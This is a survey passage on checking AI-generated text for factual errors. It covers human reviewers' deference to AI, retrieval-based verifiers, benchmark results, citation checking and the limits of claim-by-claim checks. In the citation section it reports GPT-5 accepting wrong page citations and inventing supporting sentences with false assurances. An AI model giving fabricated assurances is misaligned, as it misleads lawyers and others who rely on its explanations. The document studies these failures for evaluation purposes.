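*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. One kind of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17 points when the AI was right, but made no significant difference when the AI was wrong. People who saw the AI's outputs adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

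Experts don't always defer to AI output. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the errors planted in the AI's output and wrongly objected to 10% of its correct output. They rarely changed their own ratings, revising 21% after seeing incorrect output and 17% after seeing correct output.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed small but important errors when they read an AI agent's list of steps. A new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Teams should therefore test a review process by planting errors and counting how many remain in the final document, rather than by asking users whether the flags were helpful.

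*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) points out that when a sentence is highlighted as an error, the lawyer still has to find the right information and rewrite the passage. Its proposed system matches each fact in a summary to the testimony and suggests a correction, which the lawyer can compare with the witness's own words.

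## A second model that checks claims against sources

A verifier with access to documents can look up facts, such as dates, that it couldn't check by reading the text alone. This makes it depend less on what it learned in training, but it can retrieve the wrong document or misread what it retrieves.

### From a paragraph to a verdict

Most verifiers of this kind follow five steps. Suppose a model gives a tenant this advice, based on an imaginary case:

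> In *Harlow v. Pike* (2011), the appeal court held that a landlord who sends no written list of deductions within 30 days must return the whole deposit. It has applied that rule ever since.

1. Split the text into claims. The verifier might list three: the court decided *Harlow v. Pike* in 2011, it set out the 30-day rule in that case, and it still applies the rule. If the second claim becomes "landlords must return deposits within 30 days", the verifier will check something the model never wrote.
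2. Make each claim understandable on its own. The last sentence becomes "The appeal court has applied the 30-day rule from *Harlow v. Pike* since 2011." If the verifier takes "it" to mean another court, it will search for the wrong decisions.
3. Retrieve evidence. The verifier searches a legal database for the case and later decisions. It may find the trial court's ruling instead of the appeal, or miss a 2019 decision that overruled the case.
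4. Judge whether the evidence supports each claim. The real opinion might apply the rule only to landlords who acted in bad faith. A judge model that overlooks those words will accept the claim.
5. Combine the verdicts. If the evidence supports the first two claims but not the third, the paragraph scores 67%, although a tenant who followed it could lose in court. A stricter rule fails any paragraph with an unsupported claim.

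OpenAI's web-using grader follows a similar procedure. Vectara's judge needs no search, because it compares each summary with a supplied article.

### SAFE and human raters

Google DeepMind's SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), from 2024, is the best-known early system. By default, it runs five Google searches for each claim. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reports that SAFE was right on 76 of 100 claims on which it and human raters had disagreed. Its developers called this performance "superhuman". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, replied that "superhuman" might only mean better than "an underpaid crowd worker", since the comparison did not include professional fact-checkers.

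The 76% also leaves out every claim on which SAFE and the raters agreed, including any that both got wrong, so it doesn't measure SAFE's overall accuracy.

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested SAFE on 786 claims from biographies. Three annotators with full internet access judged each claim, and SAFE agreed with the majority 84.5% of the time. It took 28 minutes and cost about $0.49 per biography. A simpler system, which checked a Wikipedia page first and ran a single search only if that failed, agreed 89.3% of the time at a seventh of the cost. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE's extra searches often returned duplicates or distracting snippets.

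A checker can agree with human annotators on most claims and still make one kind of error much more often than the other. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports a human audit of VeriScore, a later system of the same type. The annotators confirmed 97% of its "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. At these rates, if VeriScore labelled 20% of a model's claims as unsupported, the true share would be about 15%.

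### Harder claims in research and medicine

Biographies are easy to check because one web page is often enough to verify each claim. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on 621 sentences from AI-written research reports, where the evidence may be spread over several papers. The paper's own verifier, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, searches for documents and asks follow-up questions about details missing from its summaries of them. It checks whole sentences because splitting them can introduce mistakes. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published scores.

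| Verifier | Accuracy | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | about 20% | 59% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | about 78% | 1% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | about 23% | 12% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | about 20% | 8% |

The best verifier misses about as many unsupported claims as SAFE, and is more accurate almost entirely because it raises fewer false alarms. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, accepts nearly every claim, often because a source covers the same topic.

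The benchmark may favour DeepFact-Eval, because experts revised the benchmark's labels after reading verdicts from several AI systems, including two versions of DeepFact-Eval. But the experts needed the help, since they correctly judged only 60.8% of hidden test claims with known answers when working alone in their own fields. After three rounds of reviewing the systems' verdicts and evidence, they judged 90.9% correctly.

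Results were much worse on medical advice. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, used answers about mental health and prenatal care in which clinicians had marked the errors. With the best of four retrieval methods, GPT-5.4 refuted only 25.6% of the errors, and 44% of its flags did not match an error the clinicians had marked. Judging from the percentages, the sample contained only 86 errors, so the 25.6% figure has a margin of error of about 9 points. More reasoning effort did not help, nor did searching the web instead of a fixed medical collection.

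Retrieval was the weaker stage. A grader model judged GPT-5.4's reasoning sound for 89% of claims, but only 14.5% of the passages it received were good enough on every measure. Many covered the right topic but did not settle the claim. For example, to check "adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours" against a passage that gives the dose per kilogram of body weight, a verifier would have to assume a weight and convert the units.

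### The same verifier with and without evidence

Poor evidence can be worse than none. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same prompt with different evidence. They tested it on 63 real-world claims from the fact-checking dataset AVeriTeC and 55 social-media claims about the climate.

| Evidence given to the verifier | Accuracy, AVeriTeC | Accuracy, climate claims |
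|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Passages found by matching words | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| The same, with a second search if requested | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| Passages chosen by human annotators | 87.3% | 70.9% |

On AVeriTeC, the verifier was right on 51 claims (81%) without evidence and on 24 with the retrieved passages. Some of the new errors may have been reasonable, since "not enough evidence" was a fair answer if the passages were irrelevant, but the test would have marked it wrong. The 81% may also partly reflect memory, because the model could have read about these public claims in training.

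Evidence helped much more when the verifier had good search tools or the claims were recent. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5 found 58.2% of them without tools and 84.4% when it could search the web and a case database. On *CommunityFact* (2026), a benchmark of online claims that mostly date from after the models' training, every model without web access scored below the weakest model with it.

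A checking system can find the right passage and still return the wrong verdict. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, first had a small open-weight model check 293 claims against tiny collections in which the evidence was easy to find. The final verdict was wrongly "not enough information" on 34 claims, and for 33 of those the model had all the evidence it needed. Of those 33, the model itself abstained on 15, and automatic rules meant to catch unjustified verdicts overrode it on the other 18.

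One of the claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model read a passage that contradicted this and reasoned correctly that the claim was false, but gave "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage supported the claim, the rules changed the verdict to "not enough information". When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the small collections with full ones, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by another 17 to 29 points.

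A team can diagnose its own verifier in the same way. If accuracy rises sharply when people supply the right passages, the team should improve its search. If it doesn't, a better search won't help much.

### Checking against a list of known errors

A reliable reference removes most of these difficulties. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models for his own biography and marked the mistakes himself. He then gave five judge models each biography, with a list of the false statements he had found across all the biographies, and asked which of those statements appeared in the text. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, had an F1 score of 0.93. It found 87.5% of the known errors, and 98.7% of its reports were correct.

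This is much easier than ordinary fact-checking, because the judge only has to match statements to a list of known errors. Even so, the other four judges scored between 0.29 and 0.81, and GPT-4o-mini missed two-thirds of the errors. The method can show a developer whether a new model repeats old mistakes, but finding errors that aren't on the list still requires a verifier that can search.

### Invented and misdescribed citations

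People often miss fabricated citations. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of citation checkers, describes an audit of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Peer reviewers had missed fabricated citations in 53 of them.

Looking up each citation in a database catches most invented citations, but a missing record does not prove that a source is fake. In the briefs that Liu and colleagues used, a direct lookup in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, missed 132 correct citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as hallucinations, while GPT-5 flagged only 25.0% because it more often looked elsewhere before deciding.

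Academic references have the same problem. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), an initial search by title matched 95.1% of references. At that rate, a paper with 40 genuine references would have about two the search could not find. The researchers therefore estimated the number of fakes from the rise in unmatched references since language models appeared, rather than labeling individual references as fake.

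A real source that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch, and HalluHard's results suggest that this is the error most likely to remain when a model can search. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) changed either the case or only the page number in real legal citations, then gave the verifier the text of the cited page. All fourteen verifier configurations caught at least 93% of citations to an unrelated case, but they caught only 37% to 61% of wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in legal briefs.

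In one example, a brief cited a page about competition between Atlantic City casinos as the source of a quotation about reading statements "in context." GPT-5 accepted the citation and supplied a supporting sentence that was not on the page. It gave similar false assurances for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it accepted, such as that the page "expressly states" the point. A lawyer who reads only GPT-5's explanation would probably believe it.

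Telling the verifier to check the exact page and wording caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. These are the results on court opinions:

| Verifier | Wrong pages caught | Correct citations flagged | Wrong pages caught, stricter prompt | Correct citations flagged, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |
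| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |

Suppose 50 out of 1,000 citations have the wrong page. With the stricter prompt, GPT-5.4 would catch about 37 of them and raise 185 false alarms, while Opus 4.6 would catch 26 and raise 48. GPT-5.4 is the better choice for a firm that can check every flag, but Opus 4.6 may be more useful if the firm can't.

### Bad sources and unsettled claims

A source can support a claim and still be wrong or out of date. In the medical study, Huang and colleagues found false statements even on hospital websites. A legal opinion can be real and accurately described even though another court overruled it years ago. In *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025), GPT-5 confirmed that one case had overruled another in 178 of 236 examples and wrongly denied it in 55. CourtListener doesn't record whether a precedent is still good law, so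 a verifier that relies on CourtListener has to find any later decision that overruled the precedent.

The first model and the verifier can also rely on the same inaccurate page, such as a clinic's website that gives a wrong dose. *FutureBench* (2026) tested how models respond to a false passage when told to verify it. When GPT-5.1 or o4-mini newly adopted the false claim, it usually gave up a correct answer. On about a fifth of the questions it had answered correctly at baseline, each model accepted the false passage but abstained when given a true one.

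These figures are for each model separately, so they don't show how often one page would mislead both. They are still a good reason to have the verifier search for its own sources before it opens the first model's. Two websites that copied the same press release should count as one source.

Some claims have no source that settles them. The checking instructions in *LLMpedia* (2026) allow the verdict "refuted" only if the evidence contradicts the claim. If the evidence doesn't address the claim, the verdict is "insufficient", which keeps gaps in the evidence from inflating the error rate. When Huang and colleagues also counted missing and conflicting evidence as warnings, GPT-5.4 caught 55.8% of the medical errors instead of 25.6%, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 56% to 47%.

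People also disagree about such claims. In *NewsBench* (2026), expert fact-checkers agreed only moderately on claims in AI-written news. A senior fact-checker then reviewed over 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. For 60% of them, the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

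### Omissions

A claim-by-claim check can't find what the text leaves out. Every sentence in a discharge note may match the patient's record even if the note never mentions that the patient takes a blood thinner. Leaving things out can even raise a score based on the share of correct claims. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of about 100 words, 94.5% of the claims were correct, compared with 90.5% at about 500 words.

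To find omissions, a verifier has to check the source's claims against the generated text, as the clinicians did by hand for the 450 medical notes. This requires a source, such as a transcript. When a model answers from memory, someone must first list what a complete answer should contain.

### Should a language model do the checking?

Some people argue that one language model should not verify another, because the verifier can invent support just as the first model can invent a claim. Its verdicts may also be hard to reproduce. Pavlíček and colleagues found that the same request sometimes received different verdicts. Ordinary software, by contrast, applies the same rule every time, and a person can see why a check failed.

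No simple rule can determine whether a judge's reasoning supports a lawyer's argument. People can, but a research report may contain hundreds of claims, and the experts in the DeepFact study did poorly without help. Combining people with a verifier also has limits. In the same study, when an expert started with the right answer and the AI system was wrong, the expert switched to the wrong answer about one time in six. When both started out wrong, the expert never reached the right answer.

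The two sides mostly disagree about different tasks. Software can handle several checks before a model reads anything:

| Question | Software check | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited case or paper exist? | Look up its number, name and date | Whether a missing record means a fake |
| Is the quotation on the cited page? | Search the page for the words | Whether the quotation is out of context |
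| Is the figure in the results? | Compare it with the data file | Whether the figure supports the conclusion |
| Does the code do what the text claims? | Run it and test the output | Behaviour that the tests don't cover |

A text search would have caught many of the errors that GPT-5 missed in Verma's test. Most of the altered citations came with quotations, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 accepted, the quoted words were not on the page. The search has to allow for brackets, ellipses and scanning errors, or it will reject genuine quotations.

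Running code helps check technical claims. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that checks research papers partly by running their code. Its rate of false support, where it accepts a claim it shouldn't, was 6.8%, compared with 15.3% for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. It also reached a verdict on slightly fewer claims (77.6% against 81.7%). The study compared whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of running the code.

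*Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested whether a rule-based program and a model, Claude Opus 5.5, could each trace the numbers in AI-written research papers to their source, using 129 claims that people had labelled. Opus accepted 102 claims as traceable, 11 of them wrongly. The program and Opus both accepted 52 claims, only one of them wrongly, but those 52 included just over half of the traceable claims. A fifth of the 50 claims that only Opus accepted were accepted wrongly, so *Beyond fabrication* recommends using the model's verdicts to sort such claims for human review.
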